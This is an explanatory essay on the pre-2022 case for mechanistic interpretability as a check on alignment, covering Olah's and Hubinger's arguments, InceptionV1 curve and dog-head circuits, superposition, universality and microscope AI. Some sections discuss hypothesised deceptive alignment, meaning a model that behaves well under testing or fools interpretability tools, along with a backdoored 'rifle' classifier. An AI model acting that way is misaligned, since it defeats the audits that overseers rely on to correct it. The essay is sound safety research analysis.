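# Interpretability as a check on whether AI alignment is succeeding: the case made before 2022

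## What interpretability was supposed to check, and who said so

Interpretability is research into what a trained neural network computes internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. These are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer, and the procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs score well on some objective. The developers end up with a program that works but no account of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that account from the weights and the activations, which are the values that the network's internal units take for a particular input. Chris Olah led much of the early work. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares training to ordinary programming. Programmers write source code and compile it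 into a binary, whereas training goes straight from a goal to the binary, so the researcher tries to reconstruct something like the source code that was never written.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Between 2018 and 2021, Olah, his colleagues at Google Brain and then OpenAI, and several alignment researchers argued that interpretability could help show whether alignment had succeeded. Their argument starts from a limit of testing.

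### Why passing tests leaves the question open

Suppose someone copies an image classifier and changes the copy's weights so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle". If no test picture shows both animals, the two networks can get the same score, and you can't tell from the score which one was changed. Adding more test pictures exposes the change only if some of them show both animals. The example is from *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019). AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do roughly whatever people can do.

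A model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so 10,000 clean passes are decent evidence for a failure rate below about 0.03%. But this bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the test cases, and a model in use will receive others. In *Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum contributor considered two alternatives. Developers can search for inputs that make the model fail and train on them, but they have no guarantee of finding every kind of failure. They can also try to verify the model formally, but this requires characterising the space of possible inputs, which looks hard for a system that accepts almost anything. The contributor admitted that these doubts reflected a failure of imagination and did not prove that testing must fall short.

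In a 2021 text for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah made a slightly different distinction, between known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, and unknown ones, which nobody thought to test for. Testing and human feedback deal reasonably well with known problems. To deal with unknown problems in ordinary software, engineers rely on reading and reasoning about the code, but a neural network has no code for them to read.

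The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a hypothesised model behaves well during training and testing in order to pursue other goals later. The trigger for its bad behaviour is something like the absence of a check, so testing the model removes the trigger. Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a friendly system and an unfriendly one both have reason to behave well in confinement, since good behaviour gets either of them released. A passed test multiplies the odds that a model is sound by the chance that a sound model passes, divided by the chance that a flawed one does. If sound models always pass and models with some clumsy flaw pass one time in five, a pass multiplies the odds by five. A deceptively aligned model that can recognise a test passes about as often as a sound one, so the ratio is close to one and developers learn almost nothing from the test.

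Examining a network's internals is appealing because two networks can agree on every test output and still differ inside. Hubinger's 2019 post recommended searching the internals for ordinary flaws, such as a model having learned a stand-in for the intended goal, provided the model was not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Olah's 2021 text mentioned a model that behaves well only during training, as the extreme end of the range of problems that motivated the research. Neither text reported a method that had caught such a model.

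How much any of this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. In an easy world, ordinary training rarely produces dangerously misaligned models, and in a hard world it usually does. Opinions in these years varied widely. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without further intervention from the people then concerned with the long-term future. He made this guess, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, before allowing for other researchers' opinions. It leans towards an easy world but doesn't imply one, because people might also survive a hard world by catching the bad models in time. *Transparency and AGI safety* also considered AGI fairly likely to go well by default, but still supported the research,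 partly because it could reduce uncertainty about how present methods would scale.

Olah, the best-known advocate of the case, took no side on how hard alignment would be. When asked in 2021 how he saw the alignment problem, he said that he had no very confident view, that he had often been wrong about safety, and that theorising in advance can easily lead people astray. He preferred to find out empirically how these systems might be unsafe. He was therefore not arguing from a belief that alignment is hard, and readers who quote him in support of a pessimistic or an optimistic forecast are adding their own view.

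### The texts, and whose words they are

In the Google post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) traced this interpretability research to 2015, when early attempts to visualise how a network processes images produced psychedelic scenes and the software that became known as DeepDream. Two years later the group used similar techniques to show what single neurons detect, such as buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. It published these results in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped to found for interactive, explanatory work on machine learning.

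*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed there on 6 March 2018. It opens with three reasons for explaining a network's decisions: to be confident about how it will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. It also contains an early piece of the safety case, in a passage that Hubinger later quoted at length. Olah and his co-authors wrote that people who train a model with human feedback may miss a problem that barely shows in its behaviour during training, and that feedback on how the model reaches its decisions could help. They warned that a model trained on such feedback might learn to fool the people looking at it.

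Hase and Shen noted in a 2021 survey that interpretability had grown from a bullet point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Olah co-wrote, to entire research directions in safety agendas by 2020.

Hubinger's post, published on 1 November 2019, is still the fullest early statement of the case. It paraphrases the views of Olah, who then led the Clarity team, OpenAI's interpretability group. Hubinger wrote it after much back-and-forth with Olah, and warned that everything in it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He credited whatever was new in those views to a wider intellectual community around Distill, and said that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially on safety and strategy. Olah therefore endorsed the gist of the post, but not necessarily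 its exact wording, and the post does not represent the position of a team or a school.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published on 10 March, is the most famous text of the series. Olah wrote most of it, and Nick Cammarata helped to develop the framing. It makes no safety argument and does not discuss misaligned systems or checks before release, though people often cite it as the founding document of interpretability for safety. It is about whether neural networks can support a science of their own. It proposes that researchers study individual neurons and weights as early microscopists studied cells, and it offers three deliberately speculative claims about features (properties of the input that a network represents) and circuits (features with the weighted connections between them). It says that interpretability has no agreed objects of study, methods or standards of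 evaluation, and that it could borrow its standard from natural science, so that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. When Hubinger shared *Zoom In* with alignment researchers, he linked it to Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do.

*Zoom In* still matters to the safety case because it supports the premise that networks contain something people can read. Without that, no check based on reading them will work. But evidence that people can read some small parts of a vision model is far from evidence that anyone can certify a model as safe, and *Zoom In* does not claim that it is.

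The two main sources for the safety case in Olah's own words date from 2021, when he had left OpenAI and was helping to start the AI company Anthropic. One is a long interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The other is the topic prompt for Open Philanthropy's request for research proposals, which Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead posted on his behalf in October; this is the text with the known and unknown problems. The interview is conversational, while the prompt is careful about what researchers had and had not achieved. Where either source overlaps with Hubinger's post, it is the better authority on Olah's case. They overlap considerably, even in vocabulary. Both the post and Olah in the interview use the golfing word "mulligan" for the chance to discard a bad model and train another.

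### Four uses, and the case for deliberate design

Hubinger reports four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, and says that the order is Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing. Developers search a model for dangerous properties before they deploy it, and ideally all along as they build more capable ones, and discard it if they find any.
2. Deliberate design. Researchers build models from an understanding of why models work, in place of trial and error.
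3. Feedback on process. The training procedure rewards or penalises how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, much as a teacher asks students to show their work.
4. Microscopes. People train a model, never let it act, and extract what it has learned by inspecting its internals.

Deliberate design is the least familiar of these and the most ambitious about the field as a whole. As Hubinger describes Olah's complaint, machine learning researchers mostly tried many techniques against a benchmark and kept whatever raised the score. Researchers who knew why their model worked could improve it on purpose, and would have a better idea of where it would fail. Olah also expected understanding to change researchers' attitudes, and he used bridges as an analogy. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger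 one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would be alarmed if no one had done such an analysis. In the same way, researchers who got used to understanding their models even in part would start to worry about what they did not understand.

The field would have to change what it rewarded for that to happen. Careers in machine learning depended on conference papers, which mostly depended on new benchmark records. Olah meant Distill to be enough like an academic journal that explanatory work published there would count towards a career. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits that nobody had designed.

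One worry is that people who understand models better will also build more powerful ones sooner. Olah accepted this concern but argued that the harm would come with a benefit. If design from understanding beats automated search for good network designs, progress speeds up, but the field also moves to methods that should help a good deal with alignment. If automated search works better, interpretability doesn't cause this acceleration and remains useful for audits. In the comments on the post, Raemon raised a case this leaves out: partial understanding might be enough to build a general intelligence but not enough to make it reliable. Hubinger replied that blind search can evidently produce general intelligence, since evolution did, so a lack of understanding offers little protection. Shah thought that understanding a system directly helps people build what they meant to build, and that this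 should count for more than a danger that depends on several further assumptions.

Olah himself replied that existing methods were so far ahead of principled design that interpretability would be useful well before it sped up AI progress. This somewhat eases the worry about acceleration, but it also implies that deliberate design was a distant prospect in 2019. The best example he could offer was a study of checkerboard artifacts, and he remarked that its success had less to do with a benchmark than with getting models to do what people intend.

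Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and found the first three uses good reasons to do the research, but he was less convinced by the fourth, microscopes. His main reservation about all four was that the research might not be feasible on powerful systems, which he considered the strongest argument against it. He did not think the public evidence could persuade a reader who was not already inclined to defer to the researchers. That seems right for the texts of 2019 and 2020, which describe what interpretability would be good for if it worked and show it working on a small scale in vision models.

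### Is this model safe, and how hard is alignment?

All four uses on the 2019 list concern particular models or the way people build them. But in the 2021 interview, Olah suggested a use that isn't on the list, estimating how hard alignment is. It came near the bottom of a series of fallback positions. If nobody can completely understand a powerful system, or even the part of it that handles social reasoning, he said, researchers may still catch problems with some probability as they build towards such systems. Those problems would give them a sense of how common safety problems are.

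A single discovery can settle whether a given model is safe. If auditors find that the model has a dangerous goal, its developers should not release it, whatever is true of other models. But one discovery is little evidence of how hard alignment is in general, which depends on the share of training runs that end in a dangerously misaligned model. A developer could find one bad model whether training goes wrong once in a hundred runs or ninety times. To tell these cases apart, researchers need results from many models, and they need to know how many flawed models their audits miss and how many sound ones they flag by mistake.

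## How circuits research reads algorithms from a network's weights

Every use on Olah's list assumes that people can read a trained network. Before 2022 the evidence for this came mostly from one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and it has about 10,000 neurons, the units whose activations pass from layer to layer. Olah's team spent thousands of hours on these neurons, and in *Zoom In* they put what they had come to believe into three claims about neural networks in general:

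1. Features are the basic units of a network, and each corresponds to a direction.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The claims about features and circuits come with a rider, that people can study and understand both rigorously.

The activations of a layer with n neurons are n numbers, which together mark a point in an n-dimensional space. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each neuron, and the strength of the corresponding feature is the weighted sum of the activations. Most of the team's examples are single neurons, the simplest case, where one neuron has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.

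Olah and colleagues called these claims "speculative" and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might prove wrong too. Researchers at the time disagreed even about features. Some took meaningful neurons for granted, and others thought networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns that people can't perceive.

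In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely.

### From small curves to larger ones

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and its activation falls as the curve turns away from that orientation. Colour and brightness make little difference, though the neurons respond somewhat more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour. Training rewarded the network only for naming objects, and the curve detectors formed along the way.

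Most of the input to a curve detector in 3b comes from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Take an early curve detector and a later one that prefer the same orientation. A 5×5 grid of weights connects them, with one weight for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. Write a_k(x, y) for the activation of early neuron k at position (x, y), and w_k(i, j) for its weight in grid cell (i, j). The later neuron computes

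z(x, y) = b + Σ_k Σ_(i,j) w_k(i, j) · a_k(x + i, y + j)

where i and j run from −2 to 2 and b is a constant. Its output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its output is above 0.

If you colour the 25 cells by weight, you see a curve. The weights are positive along an arc and zero or slightly negative everywhere else. They are positive along the arc because each short stretch of a large arch bends roughly the way the whole arch does, so the early detector fires there. The negative weights help distinguish an arch from a repeating texture. Suppose five cells along the arc have a weight of 1 and the other twenty have −0.2. An arch that excites the early detector only along the arc gives a total of 5. A repeating texture that excites it in every cell gives 5 − 4 = 1, which a modest threshold is enough to reject.

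Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. This is useful partly because the early detectors also fire weakly at curves turned by 180 degrees, a response that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) called an echo in *Curve Detectors*. Suppose an upside-down curve excites the upright early detector at 0.2 and the inverted one at 1. With weights of 1 and −1, each cell along the arc contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the later neuron does not fire. The detectors in 3b have no echoes, which fits this account.

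The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation that the later neuron responds to most strongly. Olah's team called such a circuit equivariant. Equivariance saves researchers work, because understanding one member of the family explains most of what the other nine do.

This reading simplifies the network in two ways. InceptionV1 compresses the early layer's many channels into a few before applying the 5×5 step, and the team multiplied these two steps together to get one readable grid, ignoring a ReLU between them. The reading also leaves out many small weights from other neurons, whose role the team did not know.

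### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

A neuron that fires at curves might be responding to something that often appears with them. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. Olah and colleagues therefore gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, several of them borrowed from neuroscientists who study vision.

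| Argument | What the researchers did and found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | They adjusted an image step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got a curve. | Causal |
| Dataset examples | They collected the photographs that excite the neuron strongly, and found curves in the expected orientation. | Correlational |
| Synthetic examples | They drew curves of chosen orientation and radius. The neuron fired only near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. | Causal, for the shapes they drew |
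| Joint tuning | They rotated photographs that excite one neuron. It gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. | Causal, for rotation |
| Implementation | They read the incoming weights and found a procedure for detecting curves. | Mechanism |
| Use | They followed the outgoing weights to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. | Mechanism |
| Hand-written circuit | They set the weights of a new network by hand, following their own explanation, and got similar curve detectors. | Reconstruction |

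Feature visualisation counts as causal because it puts something in the image only if it makes the neuron fire more. In his review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Filan pointed out that with a wide enough search space, the technique produces bizarre images that look like nothing, which suggests that researchers don't know what the neurons represent. But *Curve Detectors* reports that for curve detectors, the technique produced curves every time, even when researchers pushed it to make the images as different from one another as possible.

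The hand-written circuit is the most demanding of the seven, because setting weights by hand requires a precise explanation. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to build curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the result with the neurons in InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that the hand-written neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. So the explanation is good enough to build a curve detector, but a comparison on drawn curves can't show whether the original neurons also do anything else.

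The same limit applies to the other six. Olah and colleagues admitted that their arguments did not fully rule out a second kind of image that makes the neuron fire, and showed only that any such images must be rare or have weaker effects. Cammarata looked for them by labelling more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had responded to each. The strong activations matched his labels well. But the neuron fires at about 11% of positions in the dataset, mostly weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that he could see.

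One way to measure how much the weak activations matter is to multiply each activation by how often it occurs, which approximates how much the neuron passes on to the rest of the network. When the team did this, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The team checked this by visualising which earlier neurons had made 3b:379 fire on the unlabelled cases, and many subtle curves appeared. Cammarata had trouble seeing these himself because he was getting afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The explanation is plausible, but the check is not independent because it draws its pictures from the network's own neurons.

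A rare second cause hardly matters in a curve detector, but an audit that ignores one could miss the flaw it is looking for. The altered classifier that labels a dog together with a cat as "rifle" has a flaw of this kind. It responds to a rare kind of input, and a description of a neuron's typical behaviour could leave that response out. The curve detectors are also fragile. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations, and the team expected a search over all possible images to find worse cases.

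The team expected to spend a week on ten neurons but spent months on them. Filan did not expect an approach that relied on inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. But Cammarata and his co-authors had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, and they thought the same was usually possible for other families. A rough map of a network would then take fairly little work, but an auditor who has to rule out rare second causes needs the slower kind of study.

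### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit runs through four layers and deals with larger objects. InceptionV1 has to distinguish over a hundred kinds of dog, so many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. In the last step, both excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

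The team was surprised that training had produced a more orderly method than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For instance, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The two pathways don't fully explain the later head detectors, because other parts of the network also influence them more directly.

To test the account, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and Olah reported that the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence that the detector affects the output, because the team changed the network instead of only observing it. Neurons further from the input are harder to name. Olah's example was neuron 4b:409. From photographs alone, it might detect dogs' heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Feature visualisation showed eyes, snout and fur arranged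 as a head, which made "dog head" the best of the three explanations.

### Cars spread over dog neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but nothing that they have in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major challenge to circuits research. They reasoned that a weight between two neurons with one meaning each describes a single relation, such as "wheels count in favour of a car". If each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 relations, which nobody can consider one by one.

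The network's treatment of cars gave them a clue to how this happens. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars, and its weights are easy to read. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another dedicated car neuron. The network had already detected cars separately before mixing them with dogs, so difficulty in telling the two apart can't explain the mixture. The team named this arrangement superposition.

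They explained superposition as a way to save neurons. In a layer of n neurons, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Suppose the dog and car directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. A picture with only a car, at strength 1, then produces a false dog reading of 0.1, which a later layer can easily ignore. If both are present at strength 1, each reading is off by 0.1. Sharing neurons causes little error as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

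This makes it harder to check a network by reading it. An auditor who went through the layer after mixed4c one neuron at a time would find plenty of dog detectors and no car detector, and might conclude that the layer ignores cars. One of Olah's open questions was whether some features go unseen because they are only ever small parts of many neurons. The team hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Researchers have since tried both, mostly on language models.

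The curve detectors' preferred orientations left some gaps in the circle, which polysemantic "double curve" neurons partly filled. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later searched for directions rather than neurons and found curve features in several of the gaps. The neuron-by-neuron description of even the network's most carefully studied family was therefore incomplete, which supports the claim that features are directions.

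### What would count as a faithful reading

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes recovering readable code from a network as a kind of reverse compilation. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. This goal set Olah apart from most interpretability researchers, who sought simple approximations of what a network does in particular cases.

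In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would produce exactly the same outputs as the network or only capture what mattered. He doubted that either was possible, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Gabriel Goh, who worked in Olah's team, replied that faithfulness comes in degrees and that exact agreement is nearly impossible, if only because computers round their arithmetic. Under his working definition, a readable network is faithful if it can act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original without affecting final accuracy. This allows researchers to round the weights and delete those that make no difference to accuracy. He answered the concern about discrete code by pointing out that people understand numerical algorithms perfectly well.

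Goh's definition sets a stricter standard than most explanations of networks meet, but it has a weakness that matters for audits. In the "rifle" classifier, the weights behind the wrong label affect measured accuracy only if a test picture shows both animals, so the definition may let the researcher delete them. The resulting code would count as faithful without containing the flaw. Developers who replaced the network with this code would remove the flaw by accident, but if they kept the original network, they would have a report that missed its flaw.

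A reader of *Zoom In* soon worried on an alignment forum that researchers might become good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while missing something dangerous in the other 5%. Another suggested rebuilding a network from only the part researchers understood and measuring how much worse it performed. If performance dropped a lot, the researchers had understood less than they thought. A small drop would be reassuring about ordinary performance but would provide little evidence about rare inputs.

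By 2020, nobody had met Goh's standard for a whole network of any size. He told Wei Dai that the team was working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and making progress.

### Do other networks contain the same circuits?

If each network learns different features, researchers have to start again with every model. Olah and colleagues said that their evidence that features recur across networks was anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. These were the curve detector and a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but a detector for fur and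 a detector for dogs' bodies would also correlate, so correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same feature. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterise features carefully in many models and then show that the same weights connect them.

In an early objection, a forum commenter argued that the power of residual networks was evidence against the claims in *Zoom In*. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input, x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l), instead of replacing it as an ordinary layer does, and these networks can be extremely deep. The commenter thought they seemed to adjust the data continuously rather than follow anything like a decision tree that people could read.

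*Zoom In* had already partly answered the objection, since the team had found its two low-level features in a residual network as well. A curve detector also adds up graded evidence, so it isn't much like a decision tree, but people can still read it. The objection is stronger for later layers. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* reports that residual networks tend to form new representations in the first few layers and refine them gradually in the higher ones. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) argued that residual networks occupy a different space of functions from ordinary networks and are more than a rewritten form of them. Neither paper tests whether people can read the circuits in those higher layers, but they make it risky to assume that what holds for InceptionV1 holds there too.

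In his 2020 slides, Olah himself noted apparent exceptions to the claim about features. Some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn features that track anything meaningful. This poses a difficulty for the safety case, which concerns systems that act more than systems that label photographs.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive without it, but people would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls universality a fundamental premise, without which efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed. It defines universality more narrowly, as similar circuits in similar networks trained on similar data, whereas the 2020 claim also covered different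 tasks. Olah and colleagues' view seems right for an audit of one model, because the auditor needs only that model's circuits. But without universality, every audit would take as much work as the first, and comparing many models would be much harder.

Evidence against the narrow version came from a very small problem, addition modulo n (addition on a clock face with n hours). In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same sums had learned entirely different circuits. If networks differ on a task this simple, there is little reason to expect large models to share circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this reading. It reports that the networks' internal values have equivalent geometry and topology, so what looked like different circuits may be one circuit in different forms. It concludes only that the results "restore the possibility"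 that universality is true.

Results for larger networks are mixed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) recounts that early comparisons found few direct matches between neurons, while later ones found neurons with consistent meanings in separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects results in which networks with different starting weights, sizes, designs and tasks learned similar representations. This may be because networks mostly learn the structure of their data, which they share. But most of these results concern representations, meaning what a layer distinguishes, and two networks could distinguish the same things while computing them differently.

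Even within one model, the circuit that researchers find for a task depends on the inputs they use to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found on different inputs in five language models of the Pythia family and isolates the connections that all of them share. This shared core accounted for less of the behaviour as the models grew. Alone, it recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in a model with 70 million parameters, but only 14% in one with 1.4 billion. The core is real, since it did far better than random sets of connections of the same size. But an auditor who traced a circuit on one set of inputs could easily miss connections that matter on another.

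The broadest test so far is on vision models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 22,248 pictures of objects were to one another in the last layer before the output of each of 162 models. They broke each model's pattern of similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as one on which animals score highly. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and scored each dimension by its average agreement with its counterparts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agree only to about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of the attainable score. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and ones that were nearly unique to them.

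Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply knowledge of one model to the next, and it supports the team's guess in 2020 that some lessons might transfer between models while others don't. But the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. A catalogue of features from earlier models would therefore help an auditor most with the parts of a new model that people already find easiest to interpret. A flaw peculiar to one training run could well be in the other parts.

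## The microscope as an instrument and the microscope as a kind of AI

Olah and his colleagues used the word "microscope" for two things that are easy to confuse. *Zoom In* uses it as an analogy for research that studies the small parts of a network closely, as early biologists studied tissue. Hubinger's 2019 post uses it for a proposal about powerful AI systems, which people would read but never allow to act. Someone can accept the analogy and reject the proposal, and the evidence for each is different.

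### Hooke's drawings

Microscopes existed for about fifty years before they mattered much to science. According to Olah and colleagues, the turning point was Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings from the 1660s with the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery of cells changed biology even though it was qualitative. The team told this story because interpretability researchers worried that other scientists would not take them seriously while their results were mostly pictures and descriptions.

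To make the field more rigorous, machine learning researchers often wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers preferred to test explanations on users. Both approaches judge a method by whether it is useful. Olah's team instead wanted to know whether its own statements about a network were true. It also pointed out that a new instrument can change what a science is about. Cell biology, for example, is not just a more careful form of zoology, and nobody could have designed a good test of it before seeing a cell.

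One example from the team's own work was a set of neurons that detect fine detail next to a smooth area. These neurons confused the researchers at first, and nobody had predicted them, so no benchmark would have tested for them. The team called them perhaps "a small success" in learning a useful visual idea from a network. Some neuroscientists suggested that brains might contain similar neurons.

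The analogy is a good argument for looking before choosing a metric, but a weak one for expecting that what people see will answer questions about safety. Cells, DNA and atoms are all cases in which looking closer worked, and a list of successes doesn't show how often it fails. Understanding cells also took far longer than developers can wait when they want to check a model before release. More than 170 years after *Micrographia*, Schwann still got one of his claims about cells wrong.

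A safety question also usually concerns the behaviour of a whole model, whereas a finding about a circuit concerns a few neurons. Olah and his co-authors accepted this narrow scope for the sake of rigour. They hoped that, with enough effort, people could break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits, but Hooke's story is not evidence that this would work.

In 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, an online collection of visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in nine vision models. If a researcher claimed that a neuron in InceptionV1 detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, other people could open the pages for those three neurons and judge for themselves. The collection cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds, and it saved other groups the hundreds of hours of processor time that systematically visualising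 a network can take. OpenAI said this speed had been essential to discovering features such as the fine-detail detectors. Researchers used Microscope to learn about networks, so despite its name it is not an example of microscope AI, which is meant to teach people about the world.

### Reading a model instead of deploying it

Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI", and Olah said the idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had discussed something similar in their Distill essay *Artificial Intelligence Augmentation*. The idea is that a trained network contains information about its training data, so people who read the network also learn about the data. In an earlier essay, Olah had compared this to using a telescope. An astronomer can learn about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but what it reveals about the stars is far more interesting.

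Hubinger turned the idea into a procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model to predict a body of data and use interpretability tools to verify that predicting is all it does. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions.

Olah used Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from other AI systems. A person who types in a sentence gets only a translation. A microscope would be an interface to what the network has learned about languages in order to translate. A linguist might use it to look up how the network distinguishes two near-synonyms, without asking it to translate anything.

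Nobody deploys a microscope as an agent, so it matters less than in an audit whether the model would pursue what its developers intend. But interpretability has to achieve much more. An audit can be worthwhile even if it catches only some flaws, whereas a microscope is useless until people can extract new knowledge in a form they can understand. They also need to know that the knowledge is correct, because they could act on a false belief if they misread the network, or if they read it accurately but the network has learned something false.

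In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah ranked microscope AI as the best outcome, above a complete understanding of a powerful system. His reason was that people would have to understand the system so well that they became smarter themselves.

Hubinger's procedure also requires audits. Developers have to verify that the model performs no optimisation, which roughly means searching through options for the one that best serves some goal, and halt if they find any. Hubinger's overview gives two reasons why this might fail. First, prediction and optimisation may not be separable even in principle, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" is probably running some kind of search. Developers would have to exclude such questions, have the model estimate the answers without a search,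 or find some other way to make them safe. Second, even if prediction and optimisation are separable, a model might begin to optimise, and perhaps to deceive, before the tools could detect it. The proposal therefore still depends on catching a deceptive model, but during training rather than just before release.

### Does the safety come from training or from use?

Readers of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* debated why a microscope would be safe. One commenter, Ofer, asked whether Olah was assuming that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, are more dangerous than models trained to find patterns in data. Olah said yes, because such agents can cause a much wider range of accidents. Another reader asked why an agent couldn't also serve as a microscope. After training it, researchers could leave it disconnected from anything it might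 act on and inspect what it had learned. If that is right, any system is safe to use as a microscope as long as people only inspect it.

Gurkenglas, another commenter, came close to this view. An oracle, meaning a system that answers questions, needs some incentive to give useful answers, but microscopes "cannot help but understand". Even a misaligned system would be worth reading, because almost any goal requires an accurate picture of the world. Gurkenglas suggested giving the system almost no information about people, for instance by training it only on an abstract game, so that it couldn't design an attack specifically for humans.

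Ofer replied that a microscope has to be trained somehow. Training a model to predict the next word of a text also pushes it towards useful answers to the question of what comes next. If a microscope differs from other models only in how people use it afterwards, developers still need a safe way to train it, and should not train arbitrarily capable models for the purpose. One commenter feared that a computer training a large enough model could be dangerous even without any connection to the outside world, since the learned parameters might manipulate researchers who looked at them. With an agent, by contrast, problems might become visible while it was still small.

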